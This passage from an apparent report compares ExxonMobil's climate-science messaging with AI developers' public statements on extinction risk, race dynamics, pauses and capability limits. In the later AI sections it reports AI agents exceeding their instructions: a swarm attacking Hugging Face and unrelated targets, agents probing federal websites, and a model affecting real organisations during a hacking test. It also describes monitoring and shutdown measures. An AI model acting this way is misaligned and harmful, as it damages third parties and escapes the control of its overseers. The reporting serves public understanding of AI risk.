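The Global Climate Science Communications Plan listed trade associations and their members as the expected funders, and suggested that think tanks such as the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Marshall Institute could distribute the money. Coverage would then seem to come from scientists and educational charities.

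The plan also explains why the industry wanted to argue about science. It describes the economic case against Kyoto as valid, but says it made Americans look as if they cared more about their lifestyle than about the rest of humanity. By this reasoning, the United States could refuse to join with a clear conscience if the science did not support the treaty.

Someone leaked the plan the same month, according to Climate Files' *1998 American Petroleum Institute Global Climate Science Communications Team Action Plan*. It was a draft, and its writers were still seeking $2 million for the first few months, so it is good evidence of what they wanted to do but not of what they did. Brulle found no sign that the Global Climate Coalition ran a significant publicity campaign in 1998. Most of its members already thought the Senate would block the treaty and didn't want to pay for another campaign.

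### Counting the documents

From 1972, Mobil ran advertorials, which are paid advertisements that look like opinion articles, on the opinion page of *The New York Times* every Thursday. Most had nothing to do with the climate, but in 1997, the year of the Kyoto talks, nine of them cast doubt on climate science. In one, Mobil wrote that the science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action that could plunge economies into turmoil".

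Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared advertorials like these with the companies' other writing. They collected 187 documents, including every relevant paper that ExxonMobil had offered in its defence, and recorded whether each one presented human-caused global warming as real or doubtful.

Doubt can be reasonable, so they took each document's date into account. In documents dated up to 1990, they excused any doubt about whether the planet was warming, and in those dated up to 1995, any doubt about the human role, because those were the years when the IPCC first reached each conclusion. For example, they counted as reasonable an Exxon employee's 1982 statement that there was no unambiguous evidence of warming yet.

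| Type of document | Collected | Took a position | Accepted human-caused warming | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% | 11% mixed, 4% reasonable doubt, 2% doubt |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% | 15% reasonable doubt, 5% mixed or doubt |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% | 17% mixed, 17% doubt |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 81% doubt, 8% mixed |

The allowance for reasonable doubt greatly changes the results for the internal documents, because all but two of them date from before the IPCC's 1990 report. Without it, only 17% simply accepted human-caused warming and 61% were mixed. Those figures more realistically reflect Exxon in the early 1980s, when its scientists expected warming but dwelt on the uncertainties. Still, 14 of the 18 internal documents accepted human-caused warming at least in part, compared with 5 of the 26 advertorials.

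Supran and Oreskes also looked for mentions of stranded assets, meaning oil and gas reserves that a company might never be able to sell if governments limited emissions. They found them in 24 documents but in none of the advertorials. They estimated that the typical scientific paper had tens to hundreds of readers, while millions of people could have seen an advertorial.

### ExxonMobil's objections

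In a statement on the day of publication, ExxonMobil called the study "inaccurate and preposterous" and said activists had paid for it. Harvard University and the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charitable foundation, funded the study. ExxonMobil also said the researchers had admitted that they were wrong to accuse it of hiding its climate research. Oreskes and Supran (2017), in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, answered that they had never made that accusation.

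Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, made more substantial criticisms in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020). He objected that the researchers had examined less than 3% of the available advertorials and had blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil.

The complaint about the sample was easy to answer, since at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on global warming. For their *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), Supran and Oreskes searched 1,448 advertisements and found more that took a position. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that addressed whether humans were warming the planet and took a position on it, 28 (72%) expressed doubt. That share was somewhat lower than the original 81%, but the conclusion was the same.

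Swarup's point about the two companies was better, because most of the internal documents came from Exxon, while all the advertorials before the 1999 merger came from Mobil.

Supran and Oreskes responded by looking at the merged company alone. From 2000 to 2004, 12 of the 16 ExxonMobil advertorials that took a position expressed doubt, while ExxonMobil's scientists were publishing papers that took human-caused warming for granted. The sample is small, but this comparison avoids setting one company's research against another's advertising.

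*Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020) also shows that Mobil knew about the science. In a 1983 status report, Mobil employees wrote that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the world by 1.7 to 3.3°C, and that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. In the early 1990s, Mobil gave Columbia University $25,000 a year for climate research, partly so that Mobil's scientists could get to know the leading experts.

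Exxon questioned the science under its own name before the merger. In a 1996 publication, it called the effect of fossil fuels on the climate an "unproven theory".

ExxonMobil also relied on Kimberly Neuendorf, an expert on content analysis, the study's method of classifying texts. Neuendorf concluded that the work "lacks reliability, validity, objectivity, generalizability, and replicability", as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*. Swarup did not disclose that ExxonMobil had hired Neuendorf to write the critique for use in a lawsuit.

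The payment is a reason for caution, but it does not make Neuendorf wrong. Supran and Oreskes classified the documents themselves and could tell advertisements from journal articles, so their expectations could have affected their judgement. One of them coded all 187 documents. When both coded the same 36 separately, they agreed on the overall position 89% of the time, which shows that they applied the rules consistently but not that a neutral reader would have agreed. But they published the quotations behind their decisions, and they say ExxonMobil has never disputed their classification of any document.

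### What Raymond said, and whom ExxonMobil paid

Raymond ran ExxonMobil until the end of 2005 and kept questioning the science. In a 2000 company report, he wrote that scientists did not appear to have a consensus about the effect of fossil fuels on the climate. In 2002 he told an audience that the company did not believe anyone had demonstrated the link between fossil fuels and warming. In a 2005 television interview, he pointed to sunspots and the wobble of the Earth.

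In a 2001 speech, Raymond said that if nobody could forecast the weather a week ahead, a forecast of the climate in 100 years was suspect. This confuses two kinds of prediction. Next week's weather depends on the exact state of the atmosphere today, which nobody can measure perfectly, while the average temperature decades from now depends mostly on how much energy the planet gains and loses. Similarly, nobody can say whether it will rain in Chicago on a particular day next July, but everyone knows that July will be warmer than January.

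Also in 2001, ExxonMobil gave reporters talking points stating that the IPCC's members "are not scientists". Haroon Kheshgi, ExxonMobil's principal climate scientist, helped write several chapters of that year's IPCC report and its summary for policymakers. The report found that human activity had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years.

ExxonMobil also funded others who cast doubt on climate science, including the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that the 1998 plan had listed as a possible channel for money. Together with the API and a Koch family foundation, it helped to fund a 2005 article that disputed whether carbon dioxide was the main cause of Arctic warming, and another in 2007 that dismissed fears about polar bears. The funding gave these views a larger audience. It does not prove that the writers wrote what they were paid to write, since a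 company can look for people who already agree with it.

### Did the campaigns stop Kyoto?

The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and the oil industry took credit for that. But the most important vote came in July 1997, before the treaty existed, when the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

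The Global Climate Coalition had helped the sponsors, the Democrat Robert Byrd and the Republican Chuck Hagel, gather support. Its chief executive, William O'Keefe, said it was meeting members of Congress every week. But lobbying can hardly explain a unanimous vote by itself, and the resolution set conditions about fairness and cost, not about whether the science was right. Byrd represented West Virginia, a coal state, so he would have had reason to worry about the treaty even without lobbying.

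The coalition's best-known advertisements came from the Global Climate Information Project, which it launched with other trade associations in September 1997. The project spent $13 million on a campaign with the theme "It's not global and it won't work". The advertisements warned mainly about petrol prices and the economy. O'Keefe later said they had been very successful in turning the public against the treaty. Yet the API's plan said in April 1998 that there had been "little, if any, public resistance" to the treaty. Both sources had a reason to exaggerate, O'Keefe about what the campaign had achieved and the planners about what was left to do.

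The planners did have one piece of evidence that doubt could change opinions. A polling firm told 1,100 "informed Americans" that some scientists thought there was not enough evidence of long-term, human-caused climate change. After hearing this, 58% said they were more likely to oppose the treaty. This explains why the planners found the message attractive, but it doesn't show that the effect would have lasted or survived a reply from the other side. People also often tell pollsters that an argument has moved them when it hasn't.

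President Clinton never sent the Kyoto treaty to the Senate, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it in March 2001. When White House staff met the coalition that June, their talking points included the statement that Bush had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you". This is the most direct evidence that the industry influenced the decision, though officials have good reason to flatter lobbyists. In his own letter to senators, Bush mainly objected that the treaty exempted most of the world and would harm the economy, but he also mentioned the incomplete state of scientific knowledge. By then the White House could treat doubt about the science as a respectable reason for not acting, which was the goal of the 1998 plan.

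### What else caused the delay

Cutting emissions was bound to be difficult in a country that ran on coal, oil and gas. Voters notice the price of petrol every week, while most of the benefits of a cooler climate go to people in other countries or future generations. Several influential economists thought it sensible to move slowly. Clinton had also lost much political influence in the Monica Lewinsky scandal, and Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, had promised that the Senate would not ratify a "flawed" treaty.

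Some of the conservative groups that helped write the 1998 plan opposed government regulation on principle. They would probably have fought a climate treaty even without oil money, although they would have had less to spend. The coal and electricity industries also had much to lose from a treaty. BP's departure in 1996 did not stop the Global Climate Coalition, so Exxon's departure might not have stopped it either.

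These causes can't be neatly separated from the campaigns, because the industry also worked to make climate policy look expensive. In 1998 the coalition circulated a study it had paid for, which estimated that Kyoto would cost a family of four $2,700. An article based on one of its studies put the national cost at up to $120 billion, while the White House expected $7 billion to $12 billion. Paul Bernstein, an economist who worked on several of the coalition's studies, later admitted that they had deliberately not examined the full cost of doing nothing. Some voters who opposed the treaty because of its cost may have been relying on the coalition's estimates.

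Brulle told Grist that the coalition achieved "enormous success" on a budget of between $500,000 and $2 million a year. Brulle is more careful in the paper, noting that many other things influenced climate policy, including companies and think tanks that campaigned separately. There were no successful federal limits on carbon emissions while the coalition existed, but that would be true whether the coalition caused the delay or was merely on the winning side.

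The industry's influence is easier to see in smaller decisions. In 1993, the Clinton administration was choosing between mandatory limits and voluntary measures for its national climate plan. The coalition lobbied hard for voluntary measures, and the administration chose them. The coalition then told its parent organisation that it had played "a pivotal role", so even here the evidence is partly its own boasting. The campaigns probably made it easier for politicians to refuse to act and harder for their opponents to hold them to account, but nobody can say with much confidence how many years were lost.

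### From denial to partial solutions

In 2006, after Rex Tillerson replaced Raymond, ExxonMobil issued its first public statement that burning fossil fuels contributes to climate change, according to Matthews and Eaton (2023) in *Inside Exxon's Strategy to Downplay Climate Change*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. But of the 15 advertorials from 2005 onwards that Supran and Oreskes classed as accepting human-caused warming, 14 did so only by implication, usually by discussing ways to reduce emissions. Thirteen referred to the "risk" or "risks" of climate change. However, Supran and Oreskes also counted a scientific paper as accepting warming if it simply assumed that emissions caused it.

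Tillerson accepted that greenhouse gases contributed to warming but disputed how much anyone could know about the effects. In 2010 he told Congress that no available climate model was "competent", even though Exxon's own models from the 1980s had forecast the warming since then quite well. In 2013 he criticised people who were certain that climate change was "entirely man-made". Scientists still disagreed about how much warming to expect, so some of this was defensible. It was much harder to defend his 2017 testimony that the scientific consensus did not support calling fossil fuel emissions the "key" factor.

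Matthews and Eaton found that executives had also privately discussed how to reduce concern about warming and tried to muddle scientific findings that could hurt the business. They relied on interviews with former executives and on internal documents, some of which Exxon had given to the New York attorney general. NPR's *Exxon minimized climate change internally after conceding that fossil fuels cause it* (2023) reports that models by Exxon's scientists at the time showed troubling increases in emissions unless the world used far less fossil fuel.

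Tillerson declined to comment. In a copy of the article posted by Heins, someone speaking for Exxon's side says the people in the documents meant well and that old emails do not matter because the company is now spending billions of dollars on reducing emissions. Exxon had committed $17 billion over five years, but its plans in 2023 have no bearing on whether executives misled the public ten years earlier.

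In *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2021), Supran and Oreskes used software to compare the language of 180 documents and found that ExxonMobil's public messages overemphasised the "risk" of climate change and consumers' "demand" for energy. By describing warming as a risk and fuel use as a response to drivers' demand, an oil company can present itself as the responsible supplier that will eventually solve the problem.

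Exxon's promotion of algae fuel fitted this message. Algae absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, so burning fuel made from them returns that carbon to the air instead of adding carbon from underground. DeSmog's *Congressional Investigation Reveals New Evidence of Big Oil’s Decades-Long Campaign to Deny* (2024) recounts a 2019 video in which Exxon claimed that algae biofuels would one day power planes, ships and trucks and halve their emissions. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse called this kind of message "climate denial lite", because companies appeared to take warming seriously while undermining their own stated goals.

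Congressional investigators obtained an email in which Darren Woods, who became Exxon's chief executive in 2017, approved an algae advertisement. Other Exxon officials had said it risked wrongly implying that the research was "in scale-up mode", according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Criticized ICN Stories Publicly, But Privately, Didn’t Dispute The Findings*. By March 2023 Exxon had stopped funding algae research.

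In March 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Exxon's own scientists had doubted the fuel's prospects while the company was promoting it. An Exxon scientist has also given lawyers sworn testimony. The doubts alone do not prove that Exxon deceived anyone, because researchers often doubt that their projects will succeed, and a company may reasonably fund a project that is unlikely to. But drivers and investors who saw the advertisements had no way of knowing how unlikely the fuel was to succeed.

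## What have AI developers said, and why do they keep building?

Exxon's chief executives publicly questioned a danger that the company's own scientists had described. Sam Altman, by contrast, warned about superhuman AI before he had a company trying to build it. In February 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that such AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

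Altman thought that if an AI system wiped people out, it would more likely do so while pursuing some goal that needed the resources people use than out of hatred. He compared this to the way people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill. Programmers usually give a learning system a score to maximise, and Altman had learned as a student that programs often raise the score in ways nobody predicted. He didn't know whether superhuman AI was ten or a hundred years away, but he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to assume that it was definitely very far off.

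In June 2015, Sam Altman told a conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) also records him saying that if he were President Obama he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research, which suggests he took the risk seriously even if the first remark sounds like a joke.

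Altman and Elon Musk announced OpenAI in December 2015, aiming to spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible so that no single group would control it. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) compared this plan to breaking a nuclear monopoly by sending every household instructions for a bomb that usually explodes on the workbench. Sharing a dangerous technology prevents a monopoly but gives more people the chance to have an accident.

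### The statement of May 2023

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. Few people at the leading AI companies signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

Two months later, many of them signed the one-sentence statement on extinction from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were among the more than 350 initial signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, but Yann LeCun, who had shared computer science's Turing Award with them for their work on neural networks, did not.

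Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that a long list of remedies would have diluted the message. Chief executives could also sign the short text without promising to do anything, whereas signing the March letter would have meant interrupting their work. Altman asked for regulation that month, though, and suggested that makers of the most powerful models should need a government licence.

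Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. Oil companies' public statements, by contrast, had diverged further from their private concerns as evidence of climate change grew.

### A softer tone

Over the next year and a half, Altman and Amodei both became more cheerful in public. "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," Altman told an interviewer shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023. In July 2024 he wrote in *The Washington Post* that control of AI was the urgent question of the time, and that "democratic AI" had to prevail over "authoritarian AI" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*). In an essay that September, he mentioned only one specific drawback, disruption to jobs.

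Amodei published 14,000 words in October 2024 on how much good AI could do, partly because he had acquired a reputation as a "doomer". He and Altman toned down their warnings as they acquired more to sell, which counts against the view that the warnings were mainly marketing. The Obsolete Newsletter, which collected many of their statements, attributes the change mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as the companies grew, though it allows that the two men may have changed their minds.

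### The warnings of September 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on 12 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation note spread online. He gave two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets unrelated to its task, and some agents had sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

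Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm more capable than that one but no better aligned could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This claim is much narrower than a warning of extinction, and researchers can partly check it by testing how well new models attack simulated networks.

That same weekend, Altman replied that pacing AI did not mean stopping it. "But it should be slower than it otherwise could be," he wrote, according to ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Musk also welcomed Amodei's plan. Musk has put the chance of doom at around 20%, and Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Hinton, whose own figure is 10 to 20%, said anyone who estimates such probabilities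 "is really just making a wild guess".

### The executives who were not worried

The leaders of several other large technology companies have dismissed or ignored the danger. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, cited in The Obsolete Newsletter, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm, a concern that Exxon's public affairs department probably shared about its own company.

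Their companies have since taken some precautions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, finds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company promises to take extra care. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Meta and Nvidia are among six companies that agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

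| Company | What its leaders said | What the company has done |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg, 2016: fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid | Set capability thresholds; disclosed in August 2026 that a model had got around another company's security; agreed to outside audits |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, 2023: he has never worried about the technology, which is no different from a microwave oven | Published a policy that concentrates on risks in particular fields; agreed to outside audits |
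| Amazon | Jeff Bezos, 2018: the idea of an AI overlord is "overhyped" | Set capability thresholds |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella, 2023: "not at all worried" about AI with human-level abilities | Set capability thresholds |

These steps don't show that the executives now fear extinction. Companies that develop the most capable models need a safety policy to comply with the European Union's AI Act (Fortune, 2026), and an executive can approve one while thinking the worst scenarios are fantasy. LeCun has left Meta and founded AMI Labs, but he still considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear one.

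Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the 2023 statement even though Nadella was unconcerned. People within a company can therefore disagree as much as different companies do.

### Reasons for building it anyway

In a 2023 post about governing superintelligence, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, then three of OpenAI's leaders, gave two reasons for building it. They expected the benefits to be astonishing, and they thought trying to stop it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because costs were falling and more groups were trying to build it. They wrote that even a global surveillance regime might not prevent it.

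A careful developer can argue that if somebody is going to build the technology, it is better for a careful developer to do it. Developers differ on which rivals they fear. Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, especially China's. Altman has publicly worried about a few powerful companies controlling AI, and TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reports that people took this as a reference to Amodei.

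*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases its argument on the claim that the risk of people losing control of a model depends on how its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. On this view, a careful company makes its own models safer and can also put pressure on other companies.

Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as an example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this. His account is plausible, but as Anthropic's CEO he has a strong interest in believing it.

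Developers also say they need advanced models to learn how to make such models safe. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks with any skill. He says that using them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He describes today's models as a gold mine for such research. Amodei now sees the need to study advanced models as a reason to slow down and study the ones that exist, rather than a reason to build more capable ones.

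The benefits matter personally to Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman expects what people can do with AI to dwarf what they could do with steam engines or electricity.

But most of these benefits would still be available after a delay. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI prevented half of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. The delay would still reduce expected deaths among people alive today if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. For anyone who agrees with him,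 the benefits are a poor reason to hurry, even though they are a good reason to build AI eventually.

### The race as a game

Competition could explain why people who want to slow down keep building AI. In the example below, two AI companies, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or race. The numbers are invented, and a higher number is better for the company.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
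| A pauses | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A races | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If company B pauses, company A gets 8 by racing and 6 by pausing. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both companies race and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both paused. A promise to pause won't help, because each company would gain by breaking it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

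Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 8. If B pauses, A gets 6 by pausing and 5 by racing, so neither company has a reason to abandon a joint pause. But if B races, A still gets 3 by racing and 1 by pausing. A joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Let $p$ be the chance, in A's view, that B will pause:

$$\text{A pauses: } 6p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 5p$$

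$$\text{A races: } 5p + 3(1-p) = 3 + 2p$$

Pausing is better for A when $1 + 5p$ is greater than $3 + 2p$, so $p$ must be above two-thirds. That is a lot of trust to place in a competitor, and a collective pause is harder with more competitors. If a company had five rivals and each independently had a 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all five would pause would be about 59%.

Amodei's plan could lower the value of racing alone. It starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with employee-level access and report any broken commitments. If they caught a cheating company early, its rivals could resume training before it gained much of a lead. Executives also have less reason to race alone if they believe the winner might lose control of what it has built.

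Governments could remove the need for trust by penalising any company that races. A penalty worth 3 would reduce the reward for racing alone from 8 to 5, and the reward when both race from 3 to 0. Each company would then do better by pausing, whatever the other did. In November, Amodei asked for legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

### Someone else would sell the oil

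An oil executive in 1980 could also have said that stopping would achieve nothing, because a competitor would sell the oil instead. This would have been partly true. If one company pumps less, the price rises a little and other producers pump more, replacing part of the missing oil.

The argument that someone worse will take a company's place if it stops is more reasonable for AI than for oil. An AI developer can at least argue that its model would be less dangerous than a rival's. A barrel of oil does about the same damage to the climate whoever sells it, so Exxon could not have claimed that its carbon dioxide was safer than Mobil's.

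It is less reasonable in another respect. A better model from one AI developer gives its competitors more reason to hurry, whereas an extra barrel of oil from Exxon lowers the price slightly and gives other producers less reason to drill. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A careful company might therefore make the leading model safer while leaving everyone less time to prepare for the next one.

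Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, arguing that companies race because it is profitable and that regulation could change the incentives. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei deplored, and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market. On this view, the public should not let Amodei decide how fast the industry goes.

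Letting each company decide who counts as worse is also a problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic can each believe that they are the more careful of the two, and they can't both be right. The open letter Not For Private Gain quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as once saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". A company that meant this would need a way to recognise when another developer had become the safer choice, and a commercial company has little reason to look for one.

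If the most worried AI developers quit, many of their customers and much of their computing power would probably go to companies that worry less. The argument that someone worse would take their place is therefore a fairly good reason for them not to stop alone, but a poor one for opposing rules that would slow everybody down.

### OpenAI's pauses

In its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary safety policy, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model that reached the Critical level of risk until the company had specified adequate safeguards. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI might already have crossed that threshold.

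OpenAI did stop some of its work, as it described on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the attack, it halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold.

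OpenAI had also concluded on 7 August that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools. The monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

Even so, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Whether it kept its promise depends on what counts as adequate safeguards, and the company was rewriting the policy at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

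Anthropic took a different view that August, saying in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Four weeks later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted to slow down only if his competitors did too, as one would expect from the game.

OpenAI paused training again in September. Condon (2026) reported the decision in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet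 access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

During that pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company wanted to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

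These pauses are better evidence of sincerity than a signature on a statement, because they delayed the company's work. Exxon did not stop drilling while its scientists worked out how much carbon dioxide the oceans would absorb. But 11 days is a short pause, and only OpenAI knows how much it lost by waiting. It also had other reasons to be cautious. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused.

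Neither company has stopped expanding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in the autumn of 2026 as a year before, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, partly because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November. Fortune reported that month that the company had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

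Amodei could answer that he never proposed to slow down alone. He has carried out the part of his plan that Anthropic could do by itself, which was to bring in outside evaluators. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated.

### A limit on capability

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman wrote on November 30 that they would rather give up superintelligence altogether than let it take away people's control of their future. They want AI companies to agree on a series of limits to how capable their systems may become relative to people. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

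To measure capability, they suggested perplexity, an idea that Jakub Pachocki had put forward the week before. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. (Real models use tokens, which are words or parts of words.) If a model gave every correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. A better model might give each correct word a probability of one in eight, for a perplexity of 8. A limit would forbid companies from going below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

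Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also explained why perplexity would make a poor limit by itself. Perplexity is measured before reinforcement learning, when a model learns to do much of its useful work. A company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable through more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

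*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of overall capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, and a limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would have missed it.

A company could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that developers could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly because it would be wrong about every word with a Z, and its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. They still think a limit would be better than nothing, and harder to game than a promise to write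 a convincing safety argument.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Those details would determine whether a company could still gain more by racing alone than by joining a pause.

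## What do AI developers know that the public does not?

Enforcing a limit on how capable AI may become would require someone outside each company to know what its models can do. The company usually finds out first, and others learn what it chooses to tell them.

### Measurements and personal estimates

Exxon's scientists forecast temperatures that researchers could later check against measurements. AI developers also have hard evidence, from tests of how their own models behave.

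On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a report on a hacking exercise it had given to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

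That is a rate of 21%. If the runs were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%. The interval is wide because there were only 43 runs.

Evan Hubinger estimates that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade, but this is a personal judgement. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that he thinks the risk from current models is low. He worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. No such system exists, so nobody can have measured how it behaves.

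It is also nearly impossible to find out whether a figure like Hubinger's was a good one. Forecasters often grade a probability with the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and the score becomes informative over many forecasts. If it rains on about 10 of the 100 days when a weather forecaster gave a 10% chance of rain, the forecaster is doing well.

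Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to work out the score. Suppose instead that people are still here in 2036. A forecast of 10% would score 0.01, and a sceptic's forecast of 1% would score 0.0001. The sceptic wins, but both scores are close to perfect. The sceptic had given survival a 99% chance and the worried forecaster had given it 90%, so survival favours the sceptic by a ratio of only

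$$\frac{0.99}{0.90} = 1.1$$

Someone who began the decade thinking the two were equally likely to be right would end it about 52% confident in the sceptic. By contrast, decades of temperature readings showed that James Black's 1977 forecast was much too high and that most of Exxon's later forecasts were not.

The estimates also vary widely. Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%. It also points out that there is no scientific way to calculate the odds.

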